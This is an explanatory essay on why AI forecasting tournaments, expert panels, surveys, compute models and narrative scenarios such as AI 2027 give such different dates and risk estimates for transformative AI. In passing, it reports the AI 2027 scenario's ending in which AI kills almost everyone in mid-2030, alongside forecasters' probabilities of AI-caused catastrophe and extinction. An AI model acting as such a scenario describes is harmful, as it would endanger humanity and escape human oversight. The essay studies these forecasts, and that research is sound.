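# Why quantitative forecasts and narrative scenarios disagree about transformative AI

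## What counts as a forecast, a scenario and a disagreement between them?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed this definition in 2016, and researchers have since tried to predict when such AI will arrive and what it will do. Some give a probability or a year, while others write stories, with dates, about how events could unfold.

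Forecasts and scenarios about AI can differ widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Many of the participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 was 0.38%, according to Hadshar's account, written with the Institute. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In the ending its writers found more plausible, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

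The forecast and the scenario reflect a real difference of opinion, mixed with differences of wording and format. They are logically compatible, because a 0.38% chance is not zero and people can write a story that they think improbable. But Kokotajlo and colleagues gave their goal as "predictive accuracy", and they did not present the deadly ending as a remote possibility.

### Four kinds of source

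A forecasting tournament asks participants precisely worded questions, collects their probabilities that an event will happen by a given date, and rewards accuracy. The Institute brought together 169 people from June through October 2022, had them write out their reasons, and took them through four stages of argument, partly in teams. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for years after 2030 the organisers also asked participants to predict what the others would forecast, and rewarded those who guessed best. An expert panel produces the same kind of probability, but its organisers question the panel again at intervals.

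Surveys involve more people and require less work from each. In the main survey of AI researchers, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2047. Such surveys give a date, or a range of dates, from people who know the technology well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, points out that these people have no track record of predicting this particular development.

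Compute models derive their dates from measurable inputs, mainly computing power. The best known is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. It takes estimates of how much computation a human brain performs, projects when AI developers will have comparable resources, and produces a probability distribution over years, with its midpoint around 2050. Later models add the feedback that begins once AI speeds up AI research. Readers can change an input and see how the dates move, which they can't do with a survey. According to Sarma and colleagues, modest changes to the biological estimates shift the answer by decades.

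A narrative scenario is a dated, detailed story, which makes its writers' claims harder to identify. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Detail makes plausibility harder to achieve, since each added detail could turn out false. The team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large matters (the date, whether the AIs' goals go wrong, how far governments step in), but it had to pick something for the small ones. For instance, Lifland recalled giving a chance of maybe 10% or 20% to the exact goals that the AIs end up with in the story.

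Choosing the likeliest event at every turn would not fix this. Lifland's example is a world with a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any one month the safe guess is that nothing does. But a story that makes the safe guess every month never contains a strange event, while over two years the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. So a realistic story needs some improbable things in it, and a critic can then object to each of them. (Lifland now thinks the team probably put in too few.)

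The four kinds of source also draw on one another. *AI 2027* has a panel of numbers beside the text and research supplements behind it. The supplement on computing power came early and went almost directly into the plot. The supplement on dates came later, when moving the central events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, and by Lifland's account it mainly set out reasoning the team already had.

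### Dates, odds and thresholds

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or beats people at most or all cognitive work. A date for AGI means little unless its threshold is stated, because definitions differ on how much work the AI must be able to do. OpenAI's charter sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work". The Institute, in a survey after its tournament, set it at cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation by other means. A system that could do every office job but not plumbing might meet OpenAI's threshold, yet it could not fully substitute for human labour.

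Transformative AI has the same problem, and forecasters have to turn "as much as the industrial revolution" into something they can check. The Institute's criterion was a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier full year.

The median of a forecast is the date with even odds of earlier or later arrival, and the mode is the most likely date. They can differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 5% in 2031, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, and the median is the end of 2031. *AI 2027* takes its title from a mode. Its writers added a note in November 2025 to say that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. In this field, "median" can also mean the middle estimate in a group of forecasters.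 The tournament's 0.38% is a median of this kind, and individual members of the group may have given far higher or lower figures.

A base rate is how often similar events have happened in the past. A forecaster guessing whether a new restaurant will last five years might start with the share of earlier restaurants that did. For transformative AI, it is hard to decide which past events count as similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what tends to happen when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans reached most continents and the large mammals there died out. Both groups drew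 on history, but it doesn't settle which of these precedents AI resembles.

Last, a conditional forecast gives a probability or date on the assumption that something else happens first. The superforecasters who answered the Institute's survey after the tournament had put the median risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. When the Institute told them to assume AGI by 2070, their median rose to 1%, though some of the rise may be due to wording, since the second question asked about extinction without naming AI as the cause. Doubts about whether AGI will come in time explain only part of their low estimate.

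The arithmetic behind this matters for deciding what a disagreement is. An unconditional forecast mixes two beliefs:

P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction if no AGI)

If the last term is zero, two forecasters can report the same 1% risk while disagreeing about both how likely AGI is and how dangerous it would be. One might think AGI has a 2% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of causing human extinction if it does, while the other is certain it will arrive but puts the chance of extinction at 1%. People who agree about what AGI would do can also report very different risks because they expect it at different times. Scenarios obscure the difference between these two judgments in another way, because each chapter assumes that the events of the previous one happened. A reader who finds the last chapter convincing has accepted only that its events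 would follow if the earlier chapters came true.

### Three stages that one date can blur

Some disagreements about dates disappear once the parties specify which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Next comes deployment, when people build it into widely used products and ways of working. Finally, society measurably changes, in its productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states.

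Computer scientists typically forecast the first stage and economists the third. So a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the system could exist in 2030 and firms could then take fifteen years to reorganise around it. When American factories adopted electric power, productivity gains across the whole sector similarly lagged by two to four decades.

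It is unclear how far the precedent of electric motors applies to AI. Software reaches users almost immediately through the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, which electric motors never did. Distinguishing the three stages makes the two forecasts compatible, but it doesn't show whether the stages will be one year apart or fifteen.

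Differing definitions also don't explain the contrast between the tournament and *AI 2027*. The superforecasters and the scenario writers both considered the same final stage, extinction, and still reached very different conclusions. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that differing definitions produce some of the disagreement in the field generally, but that a substantial part remains when people use the same definition and look at the same data.

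### Three explanations and how to test them

The gap between forecasts and scenarios may come from the methods used to produce them. A questionnaire and a story may address different questions, or they may bias probability estimates in different directions. Vivid detail in a story may make an outcome feel likely, while a questionnaire's format may suggest what a normal answer looks like. If the methods cause the gap, the same person should give different answers under different methods.

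The format of a question may greatly affect the forecasts people give. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to a survey of the general public in which estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when the question asked for odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage. One of the Institute's employees, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly held considered views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are more fluent in probabilities. That is reasonable, but it is a guess. A more telling experiment would be to give the tournament's form to people who write scenarios. Answers near 0.38% would mean that the method caused most of the gap, while answers of 20% would mean that it didn't.

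The sources may also disagree because they draw on different people. The tournament put the same question to different groups using the same method, and its AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Who answers clearly makes a difference, but it is less clear which differences between the groups explain the gap.

A general tendency to worry may explain part of the disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. But the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, which a general tendency to worry would not predict alone. A good forecasting record does not guarantee scepticism either. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's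 forecasting initiative when the scenario came out, though he is only one person.

The remaining possible explanation is that the authors hold different beliefs about how AI, the economy and society work. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts depend on whether larger versions of present methods will reach AGI, how quickly AI spreads through the economy, and how fast its capability grows once it contributes to research. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the dispute over whether AGI will transform society depends more on assumptions about history, such as whether technological progress keeps accelerating, than on technical facts about AI.

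Conditional questions can help locate the source of a disagreement. If two groups differ only because one expects AGI later, their forecasts should converge when both assume that it has arrived. If the forecasts still differ, the groups disagree about something that happens after that. Organisers can repeat this with later events until they find where the disagreement begins. The adversarial collaboration tried a related method. Its participants searched for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best they found would, on average, close about 5% of the gap. So no single near-term fact they examined accounts for much of the disagreement, and most of it must come from expectations about later decades or from something other than expectations.

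In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side in the tournament moved the other much after four months of discussion, even with money on offer for good arguments. They suspect this was partly because participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier to get away with when nobody will check the answer for decades. Such stubbornness is hard to distinguish from a deep but honest difference in worldview, because argument would fail to change minds in either case.

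People and beliefs are the hardest pair to separate, since people bring their beliefs with them. We can separate them by comparing superforecasters and experts who both expect very rapid progress. If these superforecasters give risks as high as the experts do, the belief explains the difference between the groups. If they still give much lower risks, something else about the group matters. Method is also hard to separate from the other two. In the collaboration, the worried participants put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for predicting the future. Someone who trusts these arguments will be happier writing a scenario than someone who doubts them, so scenarios and tournaments differ in method, people and beliefs all at once.

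## What do tournaments, expert panels and surveys predict?

Most of the numbers people quote for when advanced AI will arrive come from four sources: the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a monthly expert panel that the Institute started in 2025, the survey of AI researchers, and the forecasting website Metaculus. Their central dates for something like AGI range from 2030 to 2060. Part of that range exists because the groups answered at different times. For example, people who finished forecasting in October 2022 did so before ChatGPT was released.

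### Who answers, and how

The 2022 tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. (Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so there must have been more than 80.) About 30 of the experts answered the AI risk questions as specialists in AI, so the tournament's "AI experts" are a small group.

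Participants first worked alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next mixed the teams so that each side could try to persuade the other, and in the last stage each team read another team's arguments. They also gave prizes for well-argued reasons. This took a lot of time. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single first forecast. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

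The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed its members regularly since June 2025 and should run through 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members work for five leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys, far longer than people spend on most surveys.

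For most quantities, the organisers ask each panellist for three figures: a median, a low figure that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For the share of American working hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, the typical expert's median was 18% and the typical low figure was 9%. An expert who gives those answers thinks there is a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%.

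Other questions have no official statistic to settle them, so the panel's later opinion settles them. In an early survey, the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid version, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. They asked what share of panellists would, in December 2030, pick each description as the closest to reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. Someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will pick "rapid" and also certain that "moderate" will get the most votes. After readers pointed this out, the Institute reworded the result.

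The survey of AI researchers reached many more people and asked much less of them. Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and six co-authors ran it in 2023 and published it in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778, or about 15%, replied. Researchers with strong opinions about the future of AI may have been more likely to reply. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still treated this as the most recent large survey, so the standard figure for what AI researchers believe dates from 2023.

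Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. Each forecaster draws a probability curve over possible dates and can change it at any time. The site combines the curves into one, giving more weight to recent entries. About 1,900 people have forecast its main AGI question. Because they are self-selected, it is hard to say whose opinion the combined curve represents. Its great advantage is that it changes in response to news, whereas the tournament's figures are fixed and the survey's won't change until someone runs it again.

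### Dates for AGI

The tournament's organisers asked for the year in which a single AI system would meet four criteria. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. In a companion post on timelines, Hadshar reports a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only 32 to 34 superforecasters and 23 or 24 experts answered.

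A second question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of an influential book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists. In 2022, the superforecasters put the chance at 20.5% by 2050 and about 75% by 2100, while the experts put it at 45.5% and 85%. Both groups therefore thought AGI would probably come this century.

The AI researchers, answering a year later, gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted. A similar survey in 2022 had put the 50% date at 2060. Between the two surveys, the date for full automation of labour (FAOL) moved from 2164 to 2116. The 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL is puzzling, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to automate every occupation. Delay in putting AI to use doesn't obviously explain the gap, because the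 FAOL question is about when occupations *could* be automated. The wording of the two questions probably accounts for some of it.

LEAP's eighth survey (Wave 8) ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. (A footnote sets a stricter bar, the *top* human performance.) The organisers asked panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and then for the year in which this would happen if it does.

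Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' was 2047. These years are conditional forecasts, and they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. For the typical expert the unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and the date with even odds is later. It comes when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts it at around 2057. The calculation is rough, since it multiplies medians that may belong to different people, but anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' even-odds date for AGI is moving it forward by several years.

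Metaculus forecasters expect AGI much earlier. In the second half of 2026, their median for the site's main AGI question was 8 November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can send text, images and audio. It must also do well on exam questions across academic subjects and in interview-level programming, and be able to assemble a model car from its parts. The Metaculus median for a weaker version of AGI was September 2027.

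These definitions must account for some of the 17-year gap between the forecasts of the Metaculus crowd and LEAP's superforecasters. A system could meet the Metaculus criteria by holding a convincing two-hour conversation, passing the exams and building the toy car, yet fail LEAP's because it did worse than a good lawyer or accountant at a tenth or more of the job. LEAP's criteria also exclude a system that does everything brilliantly but costs ten times as much as a person.

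The comparison with the 2022 tournament is closer because the two sets of tests overlap. If anything, the Metaculus set is harder, since it requires some robotics. Yet in 2026 the Metaculus crowd expected success about 30 years earlier than the tournament's superforecasters had. About a decade of that gap arose because the crowd's forecast moved after the tournament closed. Hadshar records that the Metaculus median was 2040 on closing day, so the two groups were already about 20 years apart when they had the same news available.

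The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) moved later and then back again. It was April 2030 in early 2025, June 2033 by about the end of October 2025, and 2030 again by the second half of 2026. Someone who compared only the last two figures would see a sharp shift toward earlier dates, even though the median ended about where it began.

LEAP also includes forecasts of milestones that are close enough to check. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In Wave 8 the typical expert expected a model to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, while the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. All three groups expected the longest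 80% time horizon to be between three and four hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already very close to what experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year, more than seven months away.

In 2026, superforecasters' estimates for both of these dates were slightly earlier than experts'. In 2022, they had been 14 years later. The questions and the people were different, so this doesn't prove that superforecasters changed their minds more than experts did, but "superforecasters expect AGI late" is now a poor summary of their view.

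### How much AI will change

A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not cover what it will do. To address this, LEAP uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer and forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. The scale puts credit cards at Level 7 (technologies of the decade), electricity at Level 8 (technologies of the century), agriculture at Level 9 (technologies of the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10.

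In Wave 8, the experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of being at Level 8 by 2040, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10, which leaves about 30% for Level 7 and below. The superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5% for the top three levels. The public expected less. Since Murphy and colleagues count the Industrial Revolution as a technology of the millennium, transformative AI begins at Level 9. On that reading, adding Levels 9 and 10 gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2040 for the experts and 31.5% for the superforecasters.

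These numbers are high for groups whose median date for AGI is around the middle of the century. By the same multiplication as before, the typical expert sees only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Both forecasts can be right, because AI might transform society without outperforming good professionals in every office job. The forecasts also differ because the Institute averaged the answers on the Richter scale but took medians for the dates, and a few very high estimates raise an average but have little effect on a median.

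In the 2022 tournament's follow-up survey, conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.8% that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. The Institute's criterion for transformative AI was 15% growth in a year, which neither agriculture nor the Industrial Revolution ever produced. A forecaster could therefore, without contradiction, give AI a one-in-three chance of mattering as much as agriculture and a very small chance of meeting the Institute's criterion.

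The same follow-up survey contains one contradiction. The organisers asked about 15% growth twice, once by 2070 under the name "transformative AI" and once by 2100 without the name. The 23 AI specialists gave a median of 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100, and the superforecasters gave 3.8% and 3%, though an event can't be less likely by a later date. At least some of them must not have checked one answer against the other, so differences of a few percentage points in these forecasts deserve little weight.

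Expectations on the Richter scale have risen since LEAP first asked in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed (7.18 to 7.25). The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. The superforecasters' most common choice had been "technology of the decade", but by 2026 it was also "technology of the century". Some participants changed their forecasts much more than these averages suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that over those nine months, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

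In Wave 8, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. Large majorities of experts and superforecasters thought that AI would make people better at solving problems. But 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and about half of superforecasters expected people to get worse at forming meaningful personal relationships.

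### How likely is a catastrophe?

The tournament is still the most detailed source here, because it put the same questions about AI to both groups for three different years. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The medians were as follows:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
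| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and about eight times for 2100, so the relative gap is widest for the nearest date. That fits with the experts' earlier dates for advanced AI, since people who expect the technology sooner must also allow for its dangers sooner. The pattern may also have more to do with how people use tiny probabilities than with their views on AI. A forecast of 0.0001% is one in a million, and it is hard to tell whether someone who gave that number had estimated the probability or just meant "no".

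Ezra Karger, who led the study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the numbers might be too high or too low but were still worth recording, because policy debates about extinction usually rest on unstated estimates. Correcting the forecasts against outcomes will take a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* could draw on outcomes for only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions.

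For now, the organisers use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for accurately predicting others' forecasts, as a substitute for checking forecasts against outcomes. Those who scored best gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. Karger and colleagues also found that people with strong fears about AI overestimated how worried the others were. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting the future, the low estimates deserve more trust.

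Hadshar reports some evidence that people with better reciprocal scores tend to be more accurate over short periods, but nobody has been able to test this over decades. The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, as the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may simply know what their friends think. The sample is also small, with only five people in the top fifth of the AI experts.

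Despite the low forecasts, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%) but about a fifth as likely to cause extinction.

AI researchers in general seem more worried than the tournament's specialists. In Grace and colleagues' survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI will lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was therefore below 10% on one wording and at least 10% on another. These figures are only roughly comparable with the tournament's 3%, because outcomes "as bad as" extinction include more than extinction itself.

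Metaculus forecasters, the crowd with the earliest dates, gave only a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI arrives. However, only 168 of them answered, and nobody could have collected points for correctly predicting extinction. *AI 2027* combines early dates with a high risk, but these forecasters mostly do not.

### Disagreement inside each group

Comparing only the groups' median forecasts can miss how unsure each member is and how much members of the same group disagree with one another.

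In Wave 8, individual experts' uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is much larger than the gap between experts and superforecasters. Assuming AGI comes this century, the typical expert's middle 50% range runs from 2039 to 2065, a span of 26 years, while the two groups' medians are three years apart. In the 2022 tournament, the typical superforecaster's 90% range for the four-test system ran from 2035 to 2120, and the typical expert's from 2029 to 2097. These ranges overlap for more than sixty years, so a system that arrived in 2050, for example, would surprise few people in either group.

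Members of the same group also disagree. Murphy and colleagues pooled the experts' forecasts on each question into one distribution and calculated how much of its spread came from uncertainty within each person's forecast and how much from disagreement between people. Averaged over the questions, the shares were 49% and 51%. For instance, the quarter of experts with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while the quarter with the lowest forecasts expected less than 10%.

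Profession explains very little of this disagreement. Of 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the roughly 20 expected by chance alone. Two economists on the panel are therefore likely to disagree more with each other than the average economist does with the average computer scientist.

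In the tournament, estimates of extinction risk also differed widely within a single group. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 3% among all the AI experts but 0.24% among the five with the best reciprocal scores. This roughly twelvefold difference is larger than the eightfold difference between AI experts and superforecasters, though with only five people, one change of mind could alter it a good deal. Members of one team disagreed about dates even though they had read the same evidence and discussed it. According to the team's written summary, a few expected advanced AI within a decade because they projected from the latest models, while those with later dates pointed to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

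Forecasters with similar numbers can hold different beliefs, and their median can be the same whichever of them is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, about an earlier LEAP wave, reports that panellists whose forecasts pointed in the same direction gave very different reasons for them. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a financial bubble, and others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

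The spreads in the table below therefore measure different things. For the tournament and LEAP, they show how unsure a typical forecaster was. The Metaculus range comes from the combined curve, so it also includes disagreement between forecasters, yet it is still the narrowest of the quartile ranges. For the AI researchers, the table gives the date by which their combined forecast reached 10%.

| Source | Asked | Target | Median | Spread |
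|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters (Hadshar) | June–October 2022 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2060 | 2035–2120 (90% range) |
| 2022 tournament, experts (Hadshar) | June–October 2022 | Same | 2046 | 2029–2097 (90% range) |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | HLMI: machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
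| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2023 | FAOL: every occupation can be automated | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI for non-physical work, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2039–2065 (quartiles) |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047 | – |
| Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including a Turing test and some robotics | November 2030 | March 2028–October 2036 (quartiles) |

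## How do compute and trend models arrive at their dates?

In every compute or trend model, the modeller picks a quantity that has been growing steadily, decides what level of it would amount to advanced AI, and divides the remaining distance by its growth rate. Ajeya Cotra did this with computing power in 2020. Forecasters can do the same with METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now also uses the speed of programmers and the revenue of AI companies. Modellers can often measure the past growth of these quantities, but they mostly have to guess what level would be enough.

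### Computing power and the brain

Cotra's Biological Anchors report treats computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress, according to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The report measures computing power in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. OpenAI used about 10²³ of them to train GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020.

Cotra used biology to make several guesses at how many operations it would take to train transformative AI. Some start from a network that computes about as much per second as a human brain, and the amount of training it needs depends on whether it must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. The highest guess is roughly 10⁴¹ operations, the total computation in every animal's nervous system over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted the guesses by how plausible she found them, which gave her a range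 of requirements with a probability for each.

Next she projected how much computing power developers could afford. They were spending more each year, chips were getting cheaper, and better training methods needed fewer operations to reach the same results. Multiplying the three growth factors gives the growth in "effective compute". Her best-guess version gave about a 46% chance that the necessary computing power would be affordable by 2050, and her own median date for transformative AI was also 2050. Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, called hers the most informative forecast he had found on the subject.

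In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040, and even that now looks late to many forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to her assumption about how quickly training methods would become more efficient. It draws on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who found that Cotra's figures implied effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it had grown 10.7-fold. Training methods had become three times as efficient each year, while she had assumed a yearly gain of about 30%.

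Cotra based her figure mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computing power needed to match the oldest model halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't yet work on it directly, as they can with a narrow test. Later research suggested that progress would instead be faster, because methods improve fastest on hard tasks, where there is still a lot to gain, and image recognition was an easy one. Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model.

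A simplified calculation shows how much it mattered. Suppose the requirement was twelve factors of ten above what developers used in 2020, the rough distance that Astral Codex Ten gives:

12 / log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or 2042

12 / log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 12 years, or 2032

Cotra's own dates are later because she expected growth in spending to slow. Without that slowdown, a tenfold error in the biological estimate moves the date by only one or two years. The decades-long shifts that Sarma and colleagues warn of could happen only after growth had slowed greatly. Much of the criticism focused on how strange the biological guesses were, but the growth rate mattered more.

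Astral Codex Ten concludes that AGI in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel evidently disagree. Cotra's original date could also still be right for her own target, which was more demanding than most definitions of AGI. She was forecasting AI that would raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable.

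In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop to account for AI speeding up AI research, which Cotra's model leaves out. In Davidson's model, AI takes over a growing share of the research, so chips and training methods improve faster, and the next AI can take over more. Cotra's model had given a median of 2053, slightly later than Cotra's personal view. The feedback loop moved the median to 2043. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model, he got 2030.

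According to an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model also predicted a gap of about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do them all. The later GATE model combined this kind of calculation with a model of the whole economy. Sarma and colleagues caution that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested either Cotra's model or Davidson's.

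### The length of task that AI can complete

Computing power is an input to AI, and the link from there to ability is an assumption. METR's time horizon measures ability directly, at least in software. To calculate it, METR fits a curve in which an AI model's chance of success falls as *t*, the time that a skilled person needs for the task, rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

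Horizons have doubled at fairly regular intervals. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 and at 130.8 days since 2023. To get a date, a forecaster must also choose the horizon at which AI would be good enough. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used one month of work at 80% reliability, because AI might substantially speed up AI research at that point. With a doubling time of 170 days, AI would reach that horizon four years later, in 2029.

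The same rule can start from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured for the Mythos preview in May 2026. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, which takes 5.8 doublings. The faster doubling time gives mid-2028 and the slower one mid-2029. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's update, argues that the faster pace probably won't last beyond 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, will already take up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

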